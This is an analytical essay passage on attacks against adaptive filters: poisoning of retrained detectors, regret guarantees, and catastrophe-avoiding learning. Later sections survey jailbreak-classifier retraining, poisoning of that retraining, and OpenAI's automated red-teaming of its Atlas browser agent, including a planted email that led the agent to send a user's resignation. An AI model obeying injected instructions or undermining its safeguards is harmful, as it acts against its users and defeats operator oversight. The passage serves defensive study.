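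The attacker's best move is to send a point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of his exploit. The detector accepts it, and the region's centre and edge shift slightly towards the exploit, so he can send the next point a little further out. The spammer who chases a retrained filter also places each input exactly on the current boundary, but this attacker does so in order to move it.

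How fast this works depends on the detector's memory. If it starts with $n$ clean points and keeps everything, $k$ attack points move the centre by at most $r\ln(1+k/n)$, so the effort grows exponentially with the distance. If it keeps only $n$ points and drops old ones as new ones arrive, $k$ attack points move it by $rk/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and an attacker who supplies all the new data, the numbers of points are:

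| Shift needed, in radii | Keeps everything (at least) | Keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The top row is the realistic case. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploit against recorded web traffic, and none needed a shift of more than about 0.18 radii. Unlimited memory hardly helps at that distance. It looks much safer in the bottom row, but it stops the detector from adapting when legitimate traffic changes.

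A limit on the attacker's share of the data helps far more. Suppose a fraction $\nu$ of new points comes from him and the rest are honest points that average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved by $x$ radii, his points push it outwards by $\nu/n$ per round on average, and the honest ones pull it back by $(1-\nu)x/n$. The two balance at

$$x = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

and on average the centre never gets further than this, however long he keeps trying. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by 0.053 radii at most. Patience doesn't help him here, whereas it seriously weakens the defence by delay.

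Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 exploits was used. When they simulated an attack with an exploit whose calculated share was 15.2%, it succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The simulation closely matches the calculation, but this result depends on a very simple detector and on honest traffic that doesn't change over time. A small website might also receive so little traffic that an attacker could easily supply 15% of it.

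### When the order of the data matters

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, let the attacker rewrite up to a fixed number $K$ of examples in the training stream, rather than a share of them. The rewritten examples must stay within size limits. The attacker also knows the whole stream in advance, which no real spammer does. The learner updates a linear classifier by gradient descent after every example.

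The attacker calculates how a small change to one example would affect all the later weights, changes the example in the most damaging direction, and repeats. Wang and Chaudhuri consider one attacker who wants only the final classifier to be bad and another who wants every version along the way to be bad. The second aim seems more natural against a filter in constant use, but a spammer preparing one large mailing might have the first.

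On four data sets, including one of real spam, attacks that used the order of the data did better than attacks that ignored it or only flipped labels. Attackers who cared only about the final classifier had an easier task. Learners whose steps shrink quickly were the most vulnerable, and attacks on them worked best near the start of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that such a learner depends too heavily on its first few examples. Each stream had only 400 examples, so the results are weak evidence of how large filters would fare.

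Giving later data less weight protected Kloft and Laskov's detector because they assumed it started with clean data. If the attacker is present from the start, the same weighting preserves his influence. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version depends heavily on a few inputs, such as averaging the classifier's weights over the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test this. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) still described defences as little understood.

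### Spammers who vouch for their own spam

Bursztein, writing from inside Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to throw Gmail's filter off by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers corrupt the labels, so they don't need to sacrifice a genuine newsletter. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed the filter's decisions, so his account is good evidence that people try this but doesn't show how well it works.

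Attackers also use false reports to get a competitor's legitimate content blocked. The problem extends beyond mail to language-model safeguards, where *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 workshop paper, found a retraining loop open to poisoning.

### Keeping bad data out of the next version

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, either by capping reports per user or by giving less weight to each further report. This is a practical way to keep $\nu$ small. If honest users send a million reports and each account may contribute ten, an attacker needs about 5,300 accounts to supply 5% of the total. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, since Bursztein also describes busy black markets where people trade accounts and addresses.

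He also recommends checking each new version before release. The operator can run it on live traffic without letting it make decisions, and compare its output with the old version's. The new version should also have to correctly classify a "golden" set of selected attacks and normal content.

The trust-score filter shows why an operator needs both checks. Suppose poisoning lowers the threshold by 0.1 per release, starting from 8. Each version looks almost the same as the last, but after five releases the threshold is 7.5 and a spammer with a reach of 2.5 gets in. A fixed golden set can catch this gradual change, but only if it contains manipulated spam with a score of 7.5. If it contains only the original spam with a score of 5, the new version will pass.

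Kloft and Laskov add a rollback. If the rate of false alarms on honest traffic exceeds a limit, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops the updates for a while. This closes a gap in the argument about the attacker's share, because once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts rejecting honest points and they no longer pull it back. With a limit of 0.5% on false alarms, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by at most 0.058 radii on average, slightly more than the 0.053 possible if the detector accepted every honest point.

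To measure false alarms reliably, the operator has to collect data for a while, for example 24 hours, before training on it. This delay also gives the operator time to inspect the data. But an attacker might send junk to set off false alarms and deliberately trigger a rollback to an earlier version. While updates are off, the filter doesn't change, so anyone who already knows how to get past the restored version can keep doing so.

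## What has happened in deployed systems?

Operators of real filters rarely know how far attackers can alter their inputs, and they never learn the correct labels for many examples. When they describe their systems publicly, they mostly report how long an attack kept working and how much of it a new version stopped.

### Facebook's four phases

In 2011, Facebook checked every action on its site for abuse, about 25 billion actions a day. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the contest with spammers and phishers as a cycle of four phases:

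| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Facebook hasn't noticed the attack yet | the attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response, which may include training a model | the attacker |
| Defense | The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed | Facebook |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Facebook |

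When the attacker finds a way round, the cycle starts again. Facebook wanted the attack and detect phases to be short and the defense and mutate phases to be long. The basic model of online strategic classification has no defense or mutate phase, because every sender sees the new version and finds his best response at once. Real attackers need time to do both, although Stein and colleagues warn that the defense and mutate phases can be short. The observation delay corresponds to the defense phase, and the replacement delay covers the attack and detect phases.

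One phishing campaign shows how much harm the attack phase can do. Messages from hijacked accounts led people to a page that collected their passwords. The attackers started with a few accounts and used each newly captured one to send more messages, so within a couple of hours the campaign was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded at once, and the volume fell as owners regained their accounts. Delay does far more harm when a campaign grows like this than when spam arrives at a steady rate. If a campaign doubles every hour, each further hour of delay lets through about as many messages as all the earlier hours together.

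Stein and colleagues therefore often put speed before accuracy. They argue that a false-positive rate of 2% today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, is better than 1% tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. Attackers also change their methods in the meantime, which makes the training data less relevant. But they don't account for how many innocent actions the classifier judges. If it judged all 25 billion daily actions, one extra percentage point would mean up to 250 million more false alarms a day, which could easily be worse than the attack. The argument is convincing only for a classifier that acts on a small share of the traffic. Facebook did use hand-written rules to limit when its classifiers acted. In one example, a message goes to the spam folder only if it contains a link and two classifiers give it a high score.

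Facebook also preferred features that attackers find hard to change, even if other features predicted the label better. In the theory's terms, this reduces the attackers' reach. In the talk *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) ranked web addresses as easy to change and text as even easier. Some early phishers used predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered those, they inserted punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports and the messages' source IP addresses, which forced the phishers to work through networks of hijacked computers.

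Features that are hard for attackers to change make attacks more difficult but still possible. Attackers who had networks of compromised computers used them to get around the address features. Malicious software on a victim's own computer sends from the victim's usual address, so the address doesn't help the classifier detect it.

Facebook hid some of its responses to lengthen the defense phase. A suspected phisher could still see his own messages after Facebook hid them from everyone else, so he had no sign that the filter had caught him. A genuine user flagged by mistake would have had no sign of it either, and so no reason to complain.

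Different parts of the system updated at different speeds. Simple counters, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, reached the classifiers within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complex calculations took 5 to 10 seconds, and features that needed a whole day's data, such as the number of different users who had posted a link, took up to a day. Stein and colleagues consider the slower, more complex features harder for attackers to adapt to. An operator can therefore use fast features to end the present attack sooner, slow features to hold off the next one for longer, or both, as Facebook did.

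Facebook also suppressed its response for a small holdout group of users to see what happened to inputs it would normally have blocked, for example whether people really turned down friend requests that the classifier had marked as unwanted. This resembles the rounds in which a theoretical learner accepts everybody, but it gives Facebook less information. In the theory, a sender who sees that the filter will accept him leaves his features unchanged. A spammer who doesn't know about the holdout group still disguises his message, so Facebook could learn the label but not the true features.

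Stein and colleagues' account is good evidence of the problems the engineers faced. It gives no error rates for the system as a whole and doesn't measure regret, so it is weak evidence of how well the engineers handled those problems.

### Twelve years of Android malware

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) looks at retraining over years instead of hours. The study uses Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The data from real phones cover 36,755 harmless and 41,382 malicious apps, and there is a somewhat smaller set from emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. Static features record what an app declares about itself, such as the permissions it asks for. Dynamic features count the calls it makes to the operating system while it runs. The researchers tested seven kinds of classifier under three protocols:

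- In the same-year protocol, they trained and tested on apps from the same year.
- Without updates, they trained on one year and tested on other years.
- With retraining, they trained on all the data accumulated up to a given year and tested on later apps.

The simulated attacker doesn't see the detector. He trains a simple model of his own on data from the same period, works out which few features to change in order to fool it, and tries the changed features on the real detector. These are the results for the data from real phones:

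| | Static, no updates | Static, retrained | Dynamic, no updates | Dynamic, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 87.4% | 78.2% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 59.6% | 61.5% | 77.3% | 66.6% |
| Correct decisions that the attack reverses | 18.2% | 23.6% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy under attack lost since the training year, in points | 9.6 | 1.4 | 16.9 | 18.7 |

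The paper concludes that retraining reduces the loss of robustness without removing it. For static features, the last row supports this, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two points, and the attack reversed more of the detector's correct decisions than before. The last row also compares each protocol with its own same-year result, so a weaker starting point makes the loss look smaller. For dynamic features, the retrained detectors did worse on every measure. The emulator data show the same pattern for both kinds of feature.

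For static features, the researchers' control experiments don't support their suggestion that outdated apps in the accumulated data may hold a detector back. On real phones, detectors trained on only the latest three years of data were 53.0% accurate under attack, while detectors that nobody had updated were 59.6% accurate. Training on a small sample from all the past years, about the size of one year's data, gave 64.2%, better than training on the full collection. The choice of training data affected accuracy, but using more data or newer data didn't reliably improve it.

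The study tests only part of the problem the theory describes. The apps changed over the years for many reasons, and their makers weren't responding to these detectors. The attacks also changed lists of features, and the researchers didn't check whether a working app could have those features. A second kind of attack almost always failed because rounding to permissible values removed most of its changes, so its failure isn't evidence that the detectors are robust.

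Of the deployments and simulations described here, this one comes closest to measuring regret, because it compares updated classifiers with fixed ones. But each fixed classifier was trained on a single year of data, whereas regret is measured against the best fixed classifier in hindsight.

### Retraining a filter after one example

Companies that offer language models often use a separate classifier to catch jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get an answer the model would normally refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observe that people had broken even some of the best fixed defences within hours of their release. They propose instead to accept that some attacks will succeed and to learn as much as possible from each one.

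In one study, the defender saw one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the classifier trained on these together with harmless questions. The success rate of further attacks fell more than 240-fold for familiar variants and more than 15-fold for new ones, while the classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. The average attack success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% when it trained with all the imitations.

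The halfway rule in the threshold chase failed because it learned only from the exact point where the spammer had landed and ignored where he could move next. A theoretical learner that knows how far an attacker can move can calculate the possible next positions. Peng and colleagues instead guess at them with the imitations, relying on a language model to produce attacks similar to the original.

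A fifteenfold reduction in an attack's success rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. Suppose the rate falls from 60% to 4%. If attempts are independent, the attacker now needs 25 on average to succeed, instead of fewer than two. That will deter many people, but a program can make 25 attempts very quickly. A limit on attempts per account would also help.

It is also unclear how the filter would do against attackers who adapt to it. Peng and colleagues simulated adaptation with new variants they chose themselves, for example by disguising a request with a different code, so their result shows how well the filter copes with changes its designers thought of. In the theory, by contrast, the sender sees the updated filter and picks whichever change gets past it. Peng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who know their method to further research.

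The word "rapid" in the title refers to the number of examples, since the benchmark doesn't measure time. The benchmark also assumes that somebody can identify successful attacks afterwards. Peng and colleagues think the approach works best if each failure does little harm, and may not be enough if a single answer could do a lot of harm.

*Rapid Poison* reports that production systems, including Anthropic's safeguards, now use the method, and that attackers can poison its retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws lessons from updating and deploying classifiers of this kind, warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up with a system that is good at little besides those tests. It recommends also having people regularly attack the system. During such tests, ordinary software bugs also let attacks through, and retraining the classifier can't fix those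 bugs.

### From a confirmed threat to a new version

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a classifier that screens what people send to language models and what the models answer. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, some of whom work for the company, report how long each update takes:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples | about 2 |
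| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | about 5 |
| The system checks these and selects the most useful ones | about 3 |
| The classifier trains on them | about 6 |
| Extra training, if the result isn't good enough | about 8 |

An update therefore takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand, and handled three or four new threats a month. Over two months from April 2026, the new system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

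The measured time excludes the period before anyone noticed the attack and the review before release. Even without these, if the 14 updates took 16 to 24 hours each and never overlapped, then for 224 to 336 hours, or 15% to 23% of the two months, the classifier had a weakness that Sangfor already knew about.

A new version can go into use only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score falls when the classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. For one category of misinformation, the score rose from 22 to 99. Repeated retraining can make a classifier forget old attacks, but this one didn't, and the sixth new version still scored 96 on the first threat.

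These scores come mostly from recorded traffic, and they share a weakness with external regret because they measure how the new version handles inputs that people have already sent. The learner in the threshold chase would pass such a test after every update, even while the spammer kept getting in. Ming and colleagues don't report how attackers responded to any of the six new versions, so readers can't tell from the scores how long each version kept attackers out.

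### An agent that its maker attacks first

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop of finding attacks, retraining and releasing a new version. Atlas is a web browser in which a language model can read pages and act on the user's behalf, for example by sending email. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a page or message, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI retrains the model itself to ignore such instructions. A mistake is therefore a harmful action, possibly after dozens of steps, rather than a wrong label on one input, so the mistake bounds for classifiers don't apply.

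OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on its agent. The model can try an attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's actions and full reasoning, and revise the attack before settling on it. In one demonstration, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. When a new kind of attack works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and may also change the agent's surrounding safeguards.

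OpenAI is trying to work out the attackers' best responses before it commits to a version, as the leader in a Stackelberg game does. If it finds and fixes a weakness before anyone else discovers it, Facebook's attack phase never begins. The in-house attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show them. But it has to search where outsiders will search. It found some strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's tests with human attackers nor in outside reports, which suggests that it searches differently from people and that they may find attacks it misses.

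The company doesn't say how long it takes to release a fix after discovering an attack, or what share of attacks still succeed, so readers can't tell whether the company or the attackers are faster. The company describes the early results as promising but expects attackers to keep adapting, and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### When the same attack comes again

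Some figures on repeated attacks come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects an account with written instructions to a language model and tries to get other players' models to grant access. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. The models are now old, and players defended their accounts by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the models. But the attackers were real people, and the records cover what happened after a defence changed.

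Victims of a break-in who returned to the game within a week put a changed defence in place 78% of the time. Attacks of the same family (near-copies of the same text) then succeeded less often against them. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the victims with other defenders who faced the same family over the same period. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the victims.

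This figure covers only near-copies, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who responds to the new defence with a completely different text. Its one advantage over the tests of Sangfor's classifier is that people sent these attacks while the new defence was in force.

The game also shows that attackers learn from one another. Players could read every attack on their own account, and within a week they reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, aiming them at somebody else. They used only 0.03% of comparable attacks that had reached only other players. These players could copy an attack that had just worked, whereas senders in the theory need to look at the current version to find what gets past it.

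Of the players' reuse of successful attacks in the first two weeks, 81% took place within a day. If attackers on Sangfor's classifier copied one another at the same speed, an update that took 16 to 24 hours after confirmation would come too late to stop much of the copying. The comparison is loose because the game rewarded players for attacking and showed them working attacks.

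## What does sublinear regret say about safety?

If attackers copy a successful attack within a day and an update takes nearly as long, some attacks will always get through. An operator may then care less about stopping every attack than about limiting the damage over months or years. The usual long-run guarantee is sublinear regret. It means the learner's average number of mistakes per round exceeds that of the best fixed classifier by an amount that shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary picks the senders.

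However, the guarantee applies only if attackers keep to the model's rules. It doesn't cover attackers who discover a change the operator didn't think of, or who see the learner's random draw before choosing what to send.

### The error rate falls while the number of errors grows

For a class of $|H|$ classifiers, the best regret that a learner can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$. With 1,000 classifiers, ignoring the constant, this gives:

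| Rounds | Excess mistakes | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 260 | 2.6% |
| 1 million | about 2,600 | 0.26% |
| 1 billion | about 83,000 | 0.008% |

Between the last two rows, the share falls to about a thirtieth of its previous value, while the number of excess mistakes grows about 32-fold. Someone who receives a single message will care about the share, but a company that has to compensate every victim will care about the number, which keeps growing.

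A filter may also take a very long time to reach the long run. At 10,000 messages a day, it needs 100 days to reach a million rounds and about 274 years to reach a billion. At the rate it reported in 2011, Facebook checked a billion actions in about an hour.

The guarantee is also an average over the learner's random draws. If a learner has no regret in 99 runs out of 100 and makes 260,000 excess mistakes in the other, its expected regret is 2,600, the same as if it made 2,600 excess mistakes in every run.

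### Low regret against a poor benchmark

A learner with no regret can still make many mistakes. In the trust-score filter, when only the spammer manipulated his score and his reach was 2.5, a threshold that erred half the time had zero regret because no other threshold did better. Low regret shows that the learner chose well among the classifiers it had, but all of them may have been bad.

One remedy is to give the learner more classifiers to choose from. This adds little to the regret bound, which depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 classifiers to a million raises the bound for a million rounds from about 2,600 to about 3,700. If the best new classifier has an error rate one percentage point lower than the best old one, it makes 10,000 fewer mistakes over those rounds, which more than offsets the increase of about 1,100 in the bound. The computation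 may become much slower, though, and extra classifiers don't help against a spammer who can make his message look exactly like a genuine one. To catch such messages, the operator needs features that the spammer can't change.

Some guarantees with "regret" in their name are much weaker than sublinear regret. Ahmadi and colleagues call their guarantee for deterministic learners "multiplicative regret" because it allows a multiple of the best classifier's mistakes. If the multiple is $\Delta = 10$ and the best classifier errs on 2% of inputs, the guarantee permits an error rate of 20%. It permits that gap of 18 percentage points however long the learner runs, so it doesn't guarantee sublinear regret. A learner with sublinear regret would have an error rate of about 2.3% after a million rounds, again ignoring the constant.

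### Which inputs the learner gets wrong

Regret usually counts every mistake as 1, but an attacker will try to get his most profitable messages through. Suppose an ordinary spam message wastes one cent's worth of its reader's time, while a successful phishing message costs its victim $1,000. Then 2,600 mistakes may do $26 of harm if they are all ordinary spam, or $2.6 million if they are all successful phishing messages.

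If some classifier is perfect, the harm is at most the regret times the largest single harm, or $2.6 million here. If no classifier is perfect, the harm can exceed this bound. Suppose the best classifier makes 10,000 mistakes, all on ordinary spam, and the learner makes 12,600, all on phishing. Regret is still 2,600, but the learner has done almost $12.6 million more harm than the best classifier because they misclassified different messages.

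The operator can fix this by measuring harm instead of counting mistakes. Dividing the harm of each wrong decision by the largest possible harm gives a loss between 0 and 1, and standard online learning bounds hold for any such loss. A regret of 2,600 then limits the excess harm to 2,600 times the largest single harm. This limit depends on the operator's estimate of the largest harm, and one very harmful kind of message can make it too large to be useful. If a single message could do $1 million of damage, the limit would be $2.6 billion.

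In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make a related complaint about reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeatedly tries a course of action and sees how well it went. Because regret adds up the shortfalls, it can't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. In their example of choosing drug treatments, a doctor would want to know whether the total came from rare severe complications or frequent minor side effects.

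### When the mistakes happen

A regret bound also does not limit when the mistakes happen. A learner with a bound of 2,600 over a million rounds may be wrong in each of the first 2,600 rounds. Early users would then bear nearly all the harm, and an attacker who expects this has a good reason to attack just after launch.

Sublinear regret also allows late mistakes. A learner could use the best classifier except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it deliberately uses the worst. It would make at most 1,000 excess mistakes in a million rounds and about 31,600 in a billion, so its regret would grow like $\sqrt{T}$. That is excellent by the usual standard, yet the learner never stops using the worst classifier. Dann and colleagues prove more generally that a regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, is compatible with infinitely many mistakes of the worst kind.

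Dann and colleagues propose a stricter standard called Uniform-PAC, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It limits the number of rounds with a shortfall above $\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$ at once. For instance, a limit of $1/\varepsilon^2$ allows 100 rounds with a shortfall above 0.1 and 10,000 above 0.01. A learner that meets the standard settles on the best course of action with high probability. But *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that some bad rounds may still come very late. Dann and colleagues also assume that the environment follows fixed rules, so their algorithm can't be assumed to work against attackers who change their methods.

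### Low regret requires endless experiments

Dann and colleagues show that a learner that sees only the results of what it tries cannot achieve sublinear expected regret by finding the best option and then abandoning the others.

To guarantee sublinear regret, a learner must keep trying the option that looks worse, forever. Suppose the first of two options succeeds 60% of the time and the second 50%. A learner that gives up on the second after a limited number of trials keeps its regret low. But if the second option instead succeeded 70% of the time, an unlucky run of trials could produce the same results. The learner would then give up on the better option for good, and its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Uniform-PAC avoids the endless trials by accepting a small probability of settling on the wrong option permanently.

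In online strategic classification, the equivalent of these experiments is the rounds in which Improper-Hedge accepts everyone. With 1,000 classifiers, this happens in about 2,600 of a million rounds. That is tolerable in a mail filter, but a bank would be unlikely to approve 2,600 transfers without checking them.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* mentions an alternative that uses only classifiers from the class and learns only from senders it rejects. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln|H|} + |H|\ln(|H|T)$, or about 23,000 in the same example. An operator who is unwilling to occasionally let every sender through may therefore have about nine times the regret.

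### A cap on the total

A finite mistake bound is a stronger guarantee because the total number of mistakes stops growing. With 1,000 classifiers and $\Delta = 10$, the biased vote of Ahmadi and colleagues makes at most 82 mistakes, however many rounds it runs. The total harm is therefore at most 82 times the largest harm from a single mistake, wherever the attacker places them.

The cap on mistakes depends on the assumption that some classifier in the class makes none. Even then, nobody can tell from the outside when the learner has made its last mistake. It may make 81 in the first week and the 82nd ten years later. Delay in replacing the classifier also multiplies the cap.

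### Where low regret is enough

In some settings, the long-run average is what people care about. Christiano (2021) describes one in *Low stakes alignment*, which discusses how to train AI systems to act as people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly until retraining corrects it, but the damage is small because each decision has little effect.

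His formal version has two quantities besides the number of rounds. The first, $\rho$, is the most that any single decision can matter. The second, $k$, is the latency: the operator can train the system on everything up to round $t$ before it has to decide in round $t+k$. The goal is to lose no more than the order of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that behaves as intended throughout. For ordinary spam, with $\rho$ at one cent, a latency of 100 messages and a million rounds, this comes to $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per message. For phishing at $1,000 a message, it comes to $100 million, and the guarantee is worthless. (The formula is cautious about delay. In the usual bound for late labels, regret grows only with the square root of the delay.)

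The definition of $\rho$ allows for decisions with lasting effects. Christiano measures each decision by the difference it would make if every later decision were a good one. The effect of the first decision is the difference in outcome between a system that behaves well from round 1 and one that behaves well only from round 2. The effect of the second is the difference between behaving well from round 2 and from round 3, and so on. These differences add up to the total loss. A mistake may therefore do harm for years, as long as the total harm it does stays below $\rho$.

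Christiano proposes solving the low-stakes case first and leaving catastrophes for later, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes. The square-root bound holds only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, but he expects something similar to hold for them in practice. He also warns that a low-stakes situation can still go badly wrong if things deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps that nobody understands. In a filter, this could happen if the labels didn't cover some kind of harm, because retraining can only correct what the labels show.

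The description fits ordinary mail spam fairly well. Each message does little harm, users complain about many of those that get through, and the operator can retrain within days. It fits less well if spammers can poison the training data, since Christiano requires that nothing can corrupt the training process quickly. It doesn't fit a safeguard that has to stop a language model from giving one very dangerous answer.

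### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that sublinear regret is an adequate goal only if no mistake is too serious. They call any irreparable harm a "catastrophe", from a serious medical error to an attack on critical infrastructure, and a learner with low average regret can still cause one.

Suppose some classifier is perfect, each of the learner's mistakes has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, and the learner makes as many mistakes as its guarantee allows:

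| Guarantee | Mistakes | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake bound of 82, any number of rounds | 82 | 92% |
| Sublinear regret, a million rounds | 2,600 | 7% |
| Sublinear regret, a billion rounds | 83,000 | practically zero |

The learner in the last row has a much lower error rate than the one in the middle row, but it is almost certain to cause a disaster.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show how hard learning becomes when mistakes are permanent. The learner has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where they are low forever. The learner can't tell which is which, so either action may lead to Hell.

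Some definitions of regret would still count a learner in Hell as a success. If the comparison starts from the learner's present situation, every action is equally bad, so the learner does as well as anyone could. Ordinary regret also leaves out the harm when an opponent punishes a filter forever for its first version.

### Asking before acting

A learner can avoid this problem if someone who knows the answer advises it before it acts. Plaut and colleagues model this with a mentor. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts on its own or asks the mentor what he would do. For a filter, the mentor could be a human reviewer who checks a message before it is delivered. In the usual protocol, by contrast, the true label arrives after the decision and perhaps after the harm.

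Let $\mu_t$ be the chance that the learner's action in round $t$ avoids catastrophe, assuming that there has been none so far, and let $\mu_t^m$ be the same chance for the mentor's action. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the separate chances, so regret is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Plaut and colleagues want this total to tend to zero as $T$ grows, along with the share of rounds in which the learner asks. They call such regret "subconstant". Risk that the learner has already run doesn't go away, but the total can still be smaller for a larger $T$ because the learner knows $T$ in advance and adjusts its caution to it. A learner with a billion rounds ahead is more careful from the start than one with a million, and so runs a smaller total risk.

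The learner never observes the chance of a catastrophe, because people see only whether one happened. It learns only from the mentor. To reuse an answer, it has to assume that similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If the learner copies what the mentor did for another input, its risk differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

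This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 30,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in about 480,000 rounds. With $L = 1$, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner therefore has about a 2% chance of surviving all the rounds, while the mentor would have survived for certain.

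The adversary needs more sections than the learner can ask about, but not so many that they become too narrow and local generalisation keeps wrong actions nearly harmless. Such a number exists whenever the share of queries tends to zero.

### What makes the risk disappear

The counterexample works because the mentor may follow any rule. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's rule belongs to a class that the learner knows and that is learnable in the ordinary sense. They assume either that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it meets a weaker condition and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that an adversary can't concentrate them too heavily in a small region.

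The learner then combines two methods. An ordinary online learning algorithm proposes an action, and random queries to the mentor keep the algorithm up to date, so it is seldom wrong. The learner also checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the proposed action for an input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. If not, it treats the input as unfamiliar and asks the mentor. By local generalisation, any remaining mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk.

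With a single feature, a million rounds, and constants and logarithms ignored, the settings in the 2025 paper lead to about 32 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The total added risk is about 3.2%, and the learner asks in about 3.2% of rounds. With $n$ features, the total risk and the share of queries both shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$:

| Features | A million rounds | A billion rounds | Rounds until both reach 1% |
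|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | $10^{44}$ |

These bounds show that safe learning is possible in principle, but they offer an operator very little in practice because real filters have far more than ten features. Even with one feature, the logarithm raises the number of rounds needed for a risk of 1% from $10^8$ to about $10^{14}$.

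The 2025 paper also extends the method to a learner that has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in a world where its actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets it after a failure. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret and its number of queries are both sublinear. Regret is now measured against a mentor who starts in the same state as the learner and then acts independently. If the learner had a fixed chance of ending up in Hell in the first round while the mentor stayed out, its expected regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Sublinear regret therefore rules out a fixed chance of this permanent mistake.

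### Would it work against attackers?

The theorem for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension seems promising for spam filters because it allows an adversary to choose the inputs. The version for smooth inputs doesn't suit filters because it assumes that inputs aren't too concentrated, and spammers who can see the threshold all send messages that score exactly at it.

Local generalisation is also doubtful when people disguise their messages. In the trust-score filter, a spammer with a reach of 2.5 and a genuine sender can both have a score of exactly 7. A reviewer who reads the two messages will treat them differently, but the learner, which compares only scores, would class the second as familiar and copy the decision on the first. Plaut and colleagues allow any description of the input, so a richer one might separate the two messages, but it would need more features and the guarantee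 would take effect more slowly.

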